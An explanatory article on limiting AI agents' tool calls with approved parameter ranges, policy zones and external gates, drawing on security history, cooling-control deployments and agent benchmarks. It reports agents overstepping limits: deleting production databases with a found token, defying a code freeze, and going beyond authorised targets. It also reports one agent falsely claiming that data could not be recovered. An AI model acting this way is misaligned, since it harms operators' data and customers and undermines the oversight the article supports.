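# Limiting AI agents to approved parameter ranges and policy zones

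## What it means to limit an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model, or another learned controller, that acts on a system by calling tools, which are functions that change a setting, restart a server, query a database or release new software. Limiting an agent's actions means deciding in advance which of these calls may run. People test and approve values for the parameters the agent can set, and they decide which kinds of action it may take on which systems. Separate software then checks every call against these decisions before the call takes effect, so the model itself doesn't need to change.

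### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, engineers wrap it in a program they usually call a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic language model as the model plus its harness. The harness writes the prompts, calls the tools and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person steering each step. Claude Code and OpenClaw, which *SkVM* (2026) lists among the widely used harnesses, are examples.

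The cycle is simple. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. The application sends the model the user's request together with a description of each tool: its name and the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. This is the proposed action.
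3. The application reads the arguments out of the reply and runs the operation.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, along with the conversation so far.
5. The model either requests another tool, in which case the cycle goes round again, or finishes.

Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own." Between steps 2 and 3, the action is only data, consisting of a tool's name and some arguments, which ordinary software can inspect and discard. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes the same division, in which the model proposes next steps and the harness determines what it can do.

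The operator does not always control that point. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and those calls have usually finished by the time the operator's application receives the reply. The operator can leave such a tool switched off, but the operator's application cannot check individual calls before they run.

### Two requests that should not run

Suppose a company runs an online shop and gives an agent the job of keeping it fast and up to date. The shop exists in two environments: production, which customers use, and staging, a copy for trying things out. The agent has two tools:

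- `scale(service, environment, replicas)` sets how many replicas of a service run, a replica being one of several identical copies of a program that share the traffic.
- `deploy(version, environment)` puts a version of the shop's software into use in one environment.

An approved range is the set of values for a parameter, or combinations of values, that someone has tested and permitted. Suppose a company's engineers have tested its checkout service in production with 4 to 20 replicas and approved that range. Below 4, the loss of one replica overloads the rest, and above 20, the replicas together open more connections than the database accepts. When traffic climbs, 8 replicas are running and 12 would be enough, but an agent proposes `scale(checkout, production, 120)`. The tool, service and environment are correct, but the number has an extra digit, and the request fails because 120 is outside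 the approved range.

If it had gone through, it would have caused a misconfiguration, which is a setting with the wrong value, target or breadth for the system. A range on replicas catches wrong values, but it would not catch `scale(search, production, 12)` from an agent that had mixed up two services if 12 is also an acceptable number for search.

The next morning the agent proposes `deploy(2.4.1, production)`. Version 2.4.1 exists, passed its automated tests, and may well be an improvement. But the company requires a person to approve each production release, and nobody has approved this one. Even if the release worked perfectly, running the call would be an unauthorised deployment, which is a release or change that goes live without the approval it required. The same call with `staging` in place of `production` could run at once, because staging belongs to a different policy zone. A policy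 zone is a set of actions, targets and environments that share one rule: run freely, run after approval, or never run.

The rule set is the ranges and zones written in a form that software can apply. The gate is a component outside the agent that checks each proposed action against the rule set and decides whether the action runs.

Overscope means that an action is broader or more destructive than the task needed, as when an agent scales checkout to zero and back to clear one stuck replica. Blast radius is how much of a system an action can affect if it goes wrong. A deployment to staging has a small blast radius, while one to production can affect the whole shop.

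### The idea stated formally

Write A for the set of all actions the agent could propose, meaning every tool with every combination of arguments, and s for the state of the system at a given moment. For each state the rule set picks out a subset A_ok(s) ⊆ A, and the gate runs a proposed action a only if a ∈ A_ok(s). For the shop, A_ok(s) might contain:

- `scale(checkout, production, n)` for n from 4 to 20
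- `scale(checkout, staging, n)` for n from 1 to 20
- `deploy(v, staging)` for any version v that has passed its automated tests
- `deploy(v, production)` only if s includes a person's approval of version v

An action that is not on the list of permitted actions does not run. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains why it is better to list permissions than prohibitions. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people soon notice, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

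The last entry shows why the set has to depend on s. Once a person approves version 2.4.1, the same call moves from outside A_ok(s) to inside it. Some rules are also stateful, meaning that whether they allow an action depends on earlier actions too. An example is "No more than two changes to checkout's replicas in ten minutes." For such rules, s must include a log of what the agent has already done.

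In practice the gate works from an estimate of the state of the world. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the permitted actions and tools depend on this estimate, along with the agent's level of autonomy and how long it may run before a checkpoint. Their example is a care robot instructed to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the robot is not allowed to carry out that part of the plan. The corridor to another is badly lit, so the robot may use it only below a set speed. The closed room is a policy zone and the speed limit is a parameter range, and both are derived from the same reading of the surroundings. Relying on that reading is a weakness, because a correct rule gives the wrong verdict if the reading is out of date.

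A rule set that makes A_ok(s) too large lets harmful actions run, and one that makes it too small causes false denials, which are refusals of actions the gate should have allowed. For example, if the shop's database were upgraded to handle twice as many connections, 24 replicas might become safe, but the gate would keep refusing them until someone changed the range.

Even a well-chosen A_ok(s) limits actions directly but outcomes only indirectly. Let G be the set of acceptable states, and suppose that every action in A_ok(s), taken from any state s in G, leads to another state in G. Then a system that starts in G stays in G for as long as the agent runs, regardless of what the model outputs. This condition is hard to meet in a live web service, because traffic grows and disks fail without any action by the agent, and nobody tests every permitted action in every acceptable state. For such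 a service, staying in G is better treated as a goal for the people writing the rules than as a property they can expect the system to have.

### Prompts, training and outside limits

Prompting and training are easier ways than a gate to get an agent to respect a limit. The operator can write "never run more than 20 replicas of checkout" into the prompt, the text the model reads before it starts work. Or the model's developer can train it, on examples or on people's ratings of its answers, until it habitually asks before a production release. Both methods change what the model is likely to propose, whereas a gate controls what happens to a proposal after the model makes it.

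The difference between a rule in a prompt and a gate grows with the number of actions. If a model breaks a prompt rule once in a thousand actions on average, and the slips are independent, the chance of at least one slip in a thousand actions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Better prompting or training can lower the error rate, but the chance of a slip still approaches 100% as the agent takes more actions. A working gate with a rule that covers the case blocks every forbidden action, whatever the model's error rate.

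Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, reach the same position from the history of operating systems. Agents behave differently given identical inputs, and models are unreliable at finding and fixing their own mistakes, so the two IBM researchers treat safety as a property of the infrastructure: "The platform must enforce what the agent's prompts can only request." Training is also often impractical because it alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and as Bensalem and colleagues point out, the people deploying an agent often have no access to them.

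An experiment in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) gave the agent a text checklist in one arm and placed a gate between the agent and its tools in another. The checklist could not block calls, but the gate enforced limits by refusing any call that conflicted with the current state of the job and returning the refusal as the tool's result. It refused 63 calls, 62 for steps that were already done and one for a cancelled step. These refusals fell in 29 turns of the conversation, and the agent tried again in 22 of those turns.

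The same gate let 36 errors through. When a user asked for a step whose prerequisites were still open, the agent completed the prerequisites without being asked and then carried out the step. Each call was permissible when it arrived. Prompts and training therefore still matter a great deal behind a gate, because only the model's judgement separates good actions from poor ones within A_ok(s). An agent that has the limits in its prompt may also make fewer calls that cannot succeed.

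### Where the method comes from

The gate derives from the reference monitor, which Anderson described for the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would write programs to get at data they had no right to see. Anderson proposed checking every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of authorised types of reference. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to be completely analysed and tested.

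Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But most of the operating system ran in a mode that suspended this check, and user programs relied on the operating system for essential functions such as input and output, so the check was not always in force. If the operating system itself is treated as the checking mechanism, it was far too big, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it several times.

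The requirements carry over to agents with little change. If an agent can edit the file that holds its own rule set, its gate is not tamper proof. If it can release software through a general command line as well as through its `deploy` tool, the gate is not always invoked. If the gate is a second language model, the third requirement is hard to meet, because nobody can test such a model completely.

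To enforce an approved range, a gate for agents has to read an action's arguments, which Anderson's monitor did not have to do. The 1972 design authorises kinds of access, such as read, write or execute. Under a rule of that kind, an agent allowed to scale the checkout service could set it to either 12 replicas or 120.

The standard principle for deciding how much to authorise is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, now called the blast radius. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. By this principle, an agent whose only job is scaling should not have `deploy` at all, however well it behaves.

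Least privilege depends on somebody knowing beforehand what the job needs. Steinder and Franke object that nobody can declare permissions at deployment for an agent that discovers and calls new interfaces as it reasons about a task. This is a serious difficulty for a general assistant with a command line, because A is then practically unlimited. It is much less of a problem for the shop's agent, which has two tools with five arguments between them and does a job that people did before it. Approved ranges and zones best suit agents like the shop's.

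Permission is most closely linked to testing in automated driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) defines an operational design domain as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system "is designed to function". For example, a system might drive only on one military base, only under 25 mph, or only in daylight. In its 2016 policy on automated vehicles, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked manufacturers to show through simulation, test-track and road tests that a vehicle performs as expected in normal operation, when avoiding crashes and when falling back to a safe state. Approving a range of settings similarly implies that someone has tried the system at those settings and found that it worked. Bensalem and colleagues apply the concept of an operational design domain to language-model agents and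 extend it to cover authorisation rules and policy zones as well as physical conditions.

The operator needs to decide in advance what happens after a refusal. A car that reaches the edge of its domain cannot simply stop driving. SAE International calls the required response the fallback. Either a person takes over or the vehicle reaches a "minimal risk condition", for instance by leaving the active lane before it stops. A web service has a milder version of this problem. If the gate refuses the agent's request for 120 replicas while customers are waiting to pay, checkout is still running on eight. The agent could then make a new proposal, the system could automatically step up to the top of the approved range, or it could call the engineer on duty.

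## How agents misconfigure systems when nothing stops them

An agent can damage a system when an ordinary request leaves something out, even without an attacker or a faulty tool. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in DevOps, the combination of software development and operations in which engineers release programs, clear out old files and adjust running services. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, gives an agent a harmless but often vague instruction, lets it run any command, and checks what changed.

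### How UnderSpecBench works

The benchmark has 69 task families, each a routine operation such as deleting stale branches of a code repository, rolling back a staging release or silencing a known alert. Ji and colleagues based every family on a documented incident, a catalogued security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. They wrote a fully explicit instruction for each family by hand and derived 31 variants by swapping phrases, which makes 2,208 prompts. The system, the tools and the correct action stay the same across a family's 32 wordings, so any difference in an agent's behaviour comes from the wording.

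The wordings vary along three axes:

- Intent has four levels. The clearest states the operation in full, and the vaguer ones remove context and add hints that the system is in production.
- Target also has four levels. The clearest gives the full, unique name of the object to change, and the vaguest uses a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius has two levels. The operation lands either on a contained part of the system or on a shared or production part, where a mistake spreads to others and nobody can undo it.

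These axes correspond to the action, the object and the environment. In the attribute-based access control model from NIST, the US standards agency, an authorisation decision requires these three facts and the requester's identity. A gate needs the same facts, so UnderSpecBench shows what agents do when the instruction leaves them out.

After each run, a script compares the system, including its files, command logs and services, with its state before the run. It checks the differences against a list of objects the agent should change and a list of everything it should leave alone. The script records whether the agent carried out the intended action on the right object, whether it touched a wrong object, and whether it overscoped. A run is a safe success only if the first answer is yes and the other two are no. For example, a run fails if the agent deletes the right branch but also deletes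 a neighbouring one.

Ji and colleagues ran the agents in isolated containers, with real copies of light tools such as the version-control program Git and simulations of heavier services. They turned off all confirmation, which operators are tempted to do because people soon tire of approving every step. They tested Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in the open-source harness OpenCode. They also ran Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's, Codex.

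### What the agents did

| Harness and model | Agent acted | Safe success, of all runs | Boundary crossed, of all runs | Boundary crossed, of runs with action | Agent asked a question, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
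| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

Agents crossed a boundary, meaning they touched a wrong object, overscoped, or both, in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Among only the runs in which they acted, the share was 55.8% to 67.8%. The paper's abstract gives the higher range as a share of "runs", which makes the agents look worse than they were, since in many runs they changed nothing.

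The agents also compare differently depending on whether violations are counted across all runs or only those in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and the most violations because it acted in 83% of runs. When it did act, it was about as likely to commit a violation as Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. An operator who only counted completed tasks would pick DeepSeek-v4 and also get the most harmful changes.

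Vague targets caused the most harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% with a unique target to 8.6% with the vaguest one, while the share that touched a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. When a phrase fits several objects, an agent that acts without asking is largely guessing. The most cautious configuration still acted in 36.4% of runs with the vaguest targets, and DeepSeek-v4 acted in 81.3%. Vague intent caused less harm because an agent can often work out the operation once it knows the object. In that case, safe success fell from 50.9% to 29.4%.

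Naming the target precisely takes little effort and greatly reduces overscoping, but doesn't eliminate it. Even when the prompt named a unique target, agents overscoped in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, partly because some of those prompts were vague about the operation.

Blast radius made almost no difference to how agents behaved. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained parts of a system and 64.0% on shared or production parts, and the quality of their actions was the same. Blast radius had only two levels, so this is a weaker test than the other axes, but the effect was close to zero in all five configurations. Operators therefore can't count on these agents to be more cautious when a system is live.

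Similarly, agents asked the user questions more often as the target became vaguer, but blast radius barely affected how often they asked. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something definite to ask about, whereas danger alone does not. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's harness as in OpenCode, perhaps because OpenAI's has a built-in way to ask. But in the runs where it acted instead of asking, it overstepped more often in OpenAI's harness, so an agent that asks often isn't necessarily careful when it acts.

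The kind of system mattered most for overscope. It occurred in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% on the other seven kinds of system. Routing, quotas, alerts and log retention pass through shared settings, whereas a branch or a file is a single object. An agent trying to silence one alert may therefore edit a rule that covers several services. The online shop's agent, which scales services and deploys releases, would work mostly in the two areas with the highest rates. The 77.2% is a rough figure because it rests on few task families. The paper lists seven in one place and counts three in another.

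A company can't use these percentages to predict how often it will have an accident, because only one wording in 32 is fully explicit, real operators have context the containers lacked, and many operators keep confirmation on. The comparisons between wordings and between kinds of system are more informative than the overall rates.

### Stronger and newer models

Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and more capable ones have since appeared. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task differs by a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing parameter or two contradictory records. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

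The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back. They were no more careful when the task involved changing something, correctly holding back in 58.5% of those cases, compared with 61.8% when the task was only to report. This fits the UnderSpecBench result on blast radius, and comes from different tasks and much stronger models.

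In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared only during the work, the agent had already received it in a tool's result and went ahead anyway. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Newer Claude models improved at holding back by 13 percentage points and newer Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting but worse at holding back.

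The software around the model can matter more than the model. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 500 harmless jobs and counted actions outside the scope of the request. When asked to tidy a directory, three of the four agents deleted the only copy of the production credentials along with the rubbish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a harness that prompts for confirmation before continuing, and in up to 27.7% in more permissive harnesses. The harnesses also differ in other ways, so the confirmation prompt may not account for the whole gap.

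Qu and colleagues also found good evidence that prompts can keep agents in scope. On a set of paired jobs, Claude Code never went out of scope when the prompt spelled out what it had permission to do, but did so in 17.1% of them without that text. So a written scope can work very well over a modest number of runs, provided the user thinks to write one. *SNARE* (2026) reports a rate of 19.51% over 10,000 harmless runs, but its method steers each agent towards the scenarios most likely to make it go out of scope, so ordinary use should produce fewer violations. Its rates differed by a factor of 11.9 between combinations of agent and model.

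OpenAI's more recent results are much better. The company built a test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), GPT-6 Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks.

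These results show that training can greatly reduce overstepping, so the UnderSpecBench rates may not describe agents in general. A gate is still needed, because halving the number of flags leaves the other half, and finding no violations in one test doesn't rule out rare errors. With no violations in 300 cases, the true rate could still be about 1%.

### Three incidents

On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, using Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes the event as the company's founder:

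1. The agent was doing a routine job in staging when it found that two credentials didn't match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that authorises commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the job.
4. It sent the deletion straight to Railway with that token. The volume held production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

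The agent's written rules prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. After the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected. This explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence of what led to the action because the model generated it afterwards.

The token belonged to PocketOS, and Crane had created it to manage web domains. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found it on the user's machine. Crane says that all of Railway's tokens carry full permissions. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but he admits that its token-creation process made the broadest kind the easiest to get.

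Crane's complaint is still partly right, because those narrower tokens limit where a command can act, while Crane wanted a token that could only change domains. Railway also had a 48-hour delay on deletions made through its dashboard, but the older route that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that route. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that PocketOS got its data back after a weekend in which car-rental firms had no records of some of the customers at their counters.

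The Replit incident of July 2025 was simpler. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which offers online programming tools. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the system, but the freeze existed only as instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from a database query and then ran destructive commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies.

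SaaStr had not realised that the app used one database for both development and live data, so an agent with access to the test data had access to everything. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but he restored the data by hand. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the two databases would be separated automatically. Replit now gives each published app its own production database. Masad also promised a planning-only mode to let users discuss ideas with the agent without risking live code. SaaStr thought this would help but doubted that it would truly enforce a freeze.

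The cause of the third incident is disputed. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, failed in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records a reported outage of about 13 hours. According to a summary by the US radio station WIXX, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

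Amazon rejects the claim that AI was to blame. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions under which a person or program works), and says that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. This is compatible with the account of what the agent did, since it explains why the agent was able to do it. Amazon's version is more useful for designing limits, because an operator can correct a role directly. Amazon also began requiring a second person's review for access to production.

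### Which limit would catch which failure

| Failure | Example | Limit that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 120 replicas of checkout instead of 12 | An approved range |
| Wrong environment | The Replit agent's deletion of live data during development | A policy zone that closes production, with separate data and credentials behind it |
| Excessive breadth | Deleting a whole environment to repair it | A zone that forbids destructive operations or sends them to a person, or a cap on how many objects one action may touch |
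| Wrong target inside a permitted zone | Deleting the wrong one of several old branches | No simple range or zone |

Of the errors covered here, setting wrong values has the least evidence. None of the three incidents involved a wrong value, and few UnderSpecBench tasks involve setting a number. In one that does, the agent is told to increase the traffic to a canary, a new version released to a small share of users first. Ji and colleagues based this task on a fault report in which a bad traffic weight left a service with no working routes. A range on the weight could stop that kind of error, but ranges alone would have prevented none of the three incidents.

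Limits on the environment would have prevented more of the damage. With separate test and production databases, the Replit agent could have destroyed only test data. In the PocketOS case, a gate that checked only the agent's official tools would have missed the deletion, because the agent wrote its own request to Railway instead of using a tool provided for deleting volumes. A token valid only in staging would have blocked the deletion however the agent attempted it.

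Changes that affect too much are easiest to catch when the operation is dangerous in itself. A rule can block an agent from deleting volumes or environments without any information about the agent's goal. These changes are harder to catch when the operation is normal and only its scope is wrong, as when an agent changes an alert rule that turns out to cover ten services. The gate then needs information about what depends on the alert rule.

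A wrong target inside a permitted zone passes all of these checks. If the agent may delete old branches, then deleting the wrong old branch uses a permitted action in a permitted environment and touches only one object. In UnderSpecBench, the agent touched a wrong object without overscoping in 1.2% to 2.1% of all runs, a figure obtained by subtracting the overscope rate from the rate of runs that crossed any boundary. A standing rule set would miss more errors than this, because the benchmark measures scope against the exact needs of each task, while a standing rule set has to cover many tasks and so must allow more. Some of what Ji and colleagues count as overscope would therefore also get through. Catching these errors requires knowing which object the user meant, and with the vaguest instructions only the user can supply that.

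## Setting approved ranges for parameters

Approved ranges matter most where an agent's main job is to set numbers, so most experience with them comes from physical equipment such as cooling plants and radio transmitters. The same kinds of limits also suit the online shop's agent.

### Kinds of limit

The simplest limit is on a value's type, such as whole number, decimal, text or yes/no. The `scale` tool needs a whole number of replicas, so a type check refuses both 12.5 and "twelve". Language models make such mistakes. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug discovery system in which agents running on open-source models frequently misnamed arguments, added parameters that did not exist and misunderstood what type of data a tool needed.

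A good type also specifies the unit. If a tool expects megabytes and the agent means gigabytes, a value of 8 passes a check for whole numbers, but the program gets about a thousandth of the memory it needs.

A list of allowed values suits options that have no natural order, such as regions or software versions. It also suits numbers when engineers have tested only a few of them. If they tested checkout with 2, 4 and 8 GB of memory per replica, a list can permit exactly those sizes. A range from 2 to 8 GB would also permit 5 GB, on the assumption that values between good values are also good. That assumption is reasonable for memory but not for every parameter. For example, a fan can run well at low and high speeds but shake its housing at a speed in between.

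A minimum and a maximum often guard against different failures, as checkout's limits of 4 and 20 replicas do. They may therefore need separate tests and may go out of date at different times.

Even with both in place, the agent could go from 20 replicas to 4 in a single call at the busiest hour, since both values are in range. A limit on the change per step prevents this. If n is the current number and n′ the proposed one, the rule is |n′ − n| ≤ Δ. With Δ = 4, the agent would need four calls to get from 20 down to 4, and someone could notice the load rising on the remaining replicas. The limit also slows scaling up when traffic jumps. If the agent must wait five minutes between steps, going from 4 replicas to 20 takes 15 minutes. Engineers can shorten this delay by permitting bigger steps up than down.

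Real systems combine these limits. In *Narrow and Deep* (2026), a language-model agent changes settings on a plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Before each change, software checks whether the setting is on the list for that run, whether the value is in range and whether a person has changed the plant recently. It then applies absolute limits, a step size and a waiting time, along with hourly and cumulative limits to catch repeated small changes. After writing the value, the software reads it back to confirm that the plant has the correct setting. Osprey's *Architecture Overview* describes a similar arrangement for particle accelerators. For each control channel, a database holds a minimum, a maximum and a step size, and records whether the agent may write to that channel.

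### When separate ranges fail

Suppose the shop's agent gets a third tool, `set_memory(service, environment, gigabytes)`, and the engineers approve 2 to 8 GB for each checkout replica, in whole gigabytes. The replicas run on machines with 96 GB of memory in total. During a sale, the agent scales checkout to 20 replicas, finds them slow, and proposes 8 GB for each.

Twenty replicas and 8 GB per replica are each within their approved range, but together they need 20 × 8 = 160 GB, which is more than the pool has. Depending on how the company has set up the pool, some replicas will fail to start, or machines will run out of memory and shut down programs that were working.

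The missing rule is a coupled constraint, which limits parameters jointly. If n is the number of replicas and m the memory of each in gigabytes, the rule is n × m ≤ 96. The highest permitted number of replicas then depends on their size:

| Memory per replica | Most replicas allowed |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 or 4 GB | 20 |
| 5 GB | 19 |
| 6 GB | 16 |
| 7 GB | 13 |
| 8 GB | 12 |

The two ranges alone permit 17 × 7 = 119 combinations, of which 20 exceed the pool. The engineers could keep the rules simple by narrowing the ranges until every combination fits. The ranges that preserve the most combinations are 4 to 16 replicas and 2 to 6 GB each, but they allow only 65 of the 99 combinations that fit. The other 34 would be falsely denied, including 20 replicas with 4 GB each, which might be what the sale needs.

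To apply the joint rule, the gate has to look up the parameter that the agent is not changing. When the agent proposes 8 GB, the gate reads the current number of replicas from the live system and multiplies the two. The order of changes also matters. The agent can go from 20 replicas with 4 GB each to 12 with 8 GB each if it removes replicas first, because total memory goes from 80 GB to 48 GB and then to 96 GB. If it raises the memory first, the total would reach 160 GB, so the gate rejects the change even though the end state is acceptable. A single tool that sets both values would avoid this. However, many systems replace replicas gradually, running old and new ones side by side for a while, so a cautious engineer would set the limit somewhat below 96 GB.

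If the search service shares the pool, the rule has to add up the memory of both services, and a change to search can use up memory that checkout will need. In general, a coupled constraint has the form g(x, s) ≤ b, where x is the set of all parameters, s is the state of the system and b is the limit. A plain maximum is the special case in which g is a single parameter.

### Data-centre cooling

The best-known early use of such limits on a learned controller is in Google's data centres. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to the operators. Carrying out the recommendations took the operators too much effort, according to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, so the companies let a new version act directly. It works in a five-minute cycle:

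1. The system reads thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discards combinations that break the operators' safety constraints and those in which it has little confidence, then picks the one that should use least energy.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the choice against a separate set of constraints before carrying it out.

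Operators can take back control at any time, which returns the plant to its older rules. Google and DeepMind confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in exchange for reliability.

The improvement in energy efficiency nevertheless grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the growth to additional training data and describe wider boundaries as a future step, so substantial gains seem to have been possible within the narrow limits. The size of the gain is less certain because they compared the system with the plant's performance before AI control, when weather and server load may have been different. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such savings figures are not always comparable and may be of little use to other operators in judging their own sites.

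A separate Google project applied a range and a step limit to the fans and water valves on a server floor. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, had their controller learn how the floor responds by trying settings at random, so it needed firm limits from the start. Every 30 seconds it changed each setting u to

u′ = max(u_min, min(u_max, u + v)), with v drawn at random between −Δ and Δ.

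Here Δ is the largest permitted change per step, which is limited because big jumps can wear out the hardware. The outer terms move any value that would leave the range to the nearest edge of the range.

Controlled evidence came later, when Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the data-centre method to a university campus and a large commercial building. They worked with Trane, a building controls supplier. Their controller, BCOOLER, alternated day by day with Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each site. After adjusting for outside temperature and cooling demand, BCOOLER used about 9% and 13% less energy at the two sites. Trane's rules had been tuned before the trial, which made the comparison more demanding. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this is still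 only two experiments and not a broad, lasting rollout.

BCOOLER's limits are a good real-world example. At one site it had twelve settings, including the water temperature for each of three chillers (40 to 52 °F), the number of cooling towers (one to three), and the pump flow (700 to 5,400 gallons per minute). It also had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations. An action constraint limits what the controller sets, and software can guarantee that it is met. An observation constraint limits what happens afterwards, such as requiring the supply water to stay at or below 45 °F, so the controller has to predict whether an action will satisfy it. BCOOLER used ten neural networks to make each prediction, added the spread of their predictions to the average as a safety margin, and discarded any action whose result exceeded the limit. The weather or a poor prediction could still cause a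 violation.

The constraints were hard to write. Facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to state every rule in advance. Some constraints conflicted and left no permitted action, so control went back to Trane's system while the engineers worked out which rules clashed. Luo and colleagues also noticed the old controller taking actions that BCOOLER would have chosen but the constraints forbade, and they relaxed those limits with Trane's help. When an agent takes over from people or older software, if the new rules forbid something the predecessor regularly and safely did, the range is probably too tight.

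*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, reports a later result that supports putting limits outside the controller. One controller first imitated existing behaviour, and software then corrected its actions. It broke temperature limits far less often than a controller trained with penalties for overheating.

Data center operators have been slow to adopt AI control, even within approved ranges. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, 31% of respondents would let a trained AI system set parameters such as cooling temperatures within predefined ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. Only 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment, up from 14%. Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, lists loss of control and unclear accountability among the common objections,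 but notes that AI control of cooling has a proven record of improving efficiency. The vendor Vigilent says its product has never caused an outage since it began using machine learning for cooling in 2008. It credits safeguards that switch to full cooling if the AI fails, but few software services have such a harmless fallback.

### Where the numbers come from

Engineers often describe a range as "validated", but how much that word can promise depends on where the numbers came from.

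For a web service, the approved range usually comes from a load test. Engineers send artificial traffic to a copy of the service, change a setting step by step and note where errors or delays become unacceptable. They then end the range some way short of that point. This shows only that the tested version met its targets on those machines, with that mix of traffic, for as long as the test ran, so a one-hour test could easily miss a slow memory leak.

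Load tests also cover few combinations of settings. Luo and colleagues counted on the order of 10 million combinations of their twelve settings, even with four values for each continuous setting. Testing one combination every five minutes, the interval at which BCOOLER acts, would take about 95 years. Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and should include extremes that are likely to compete for the same resource, such as the most replicas with the most memory.

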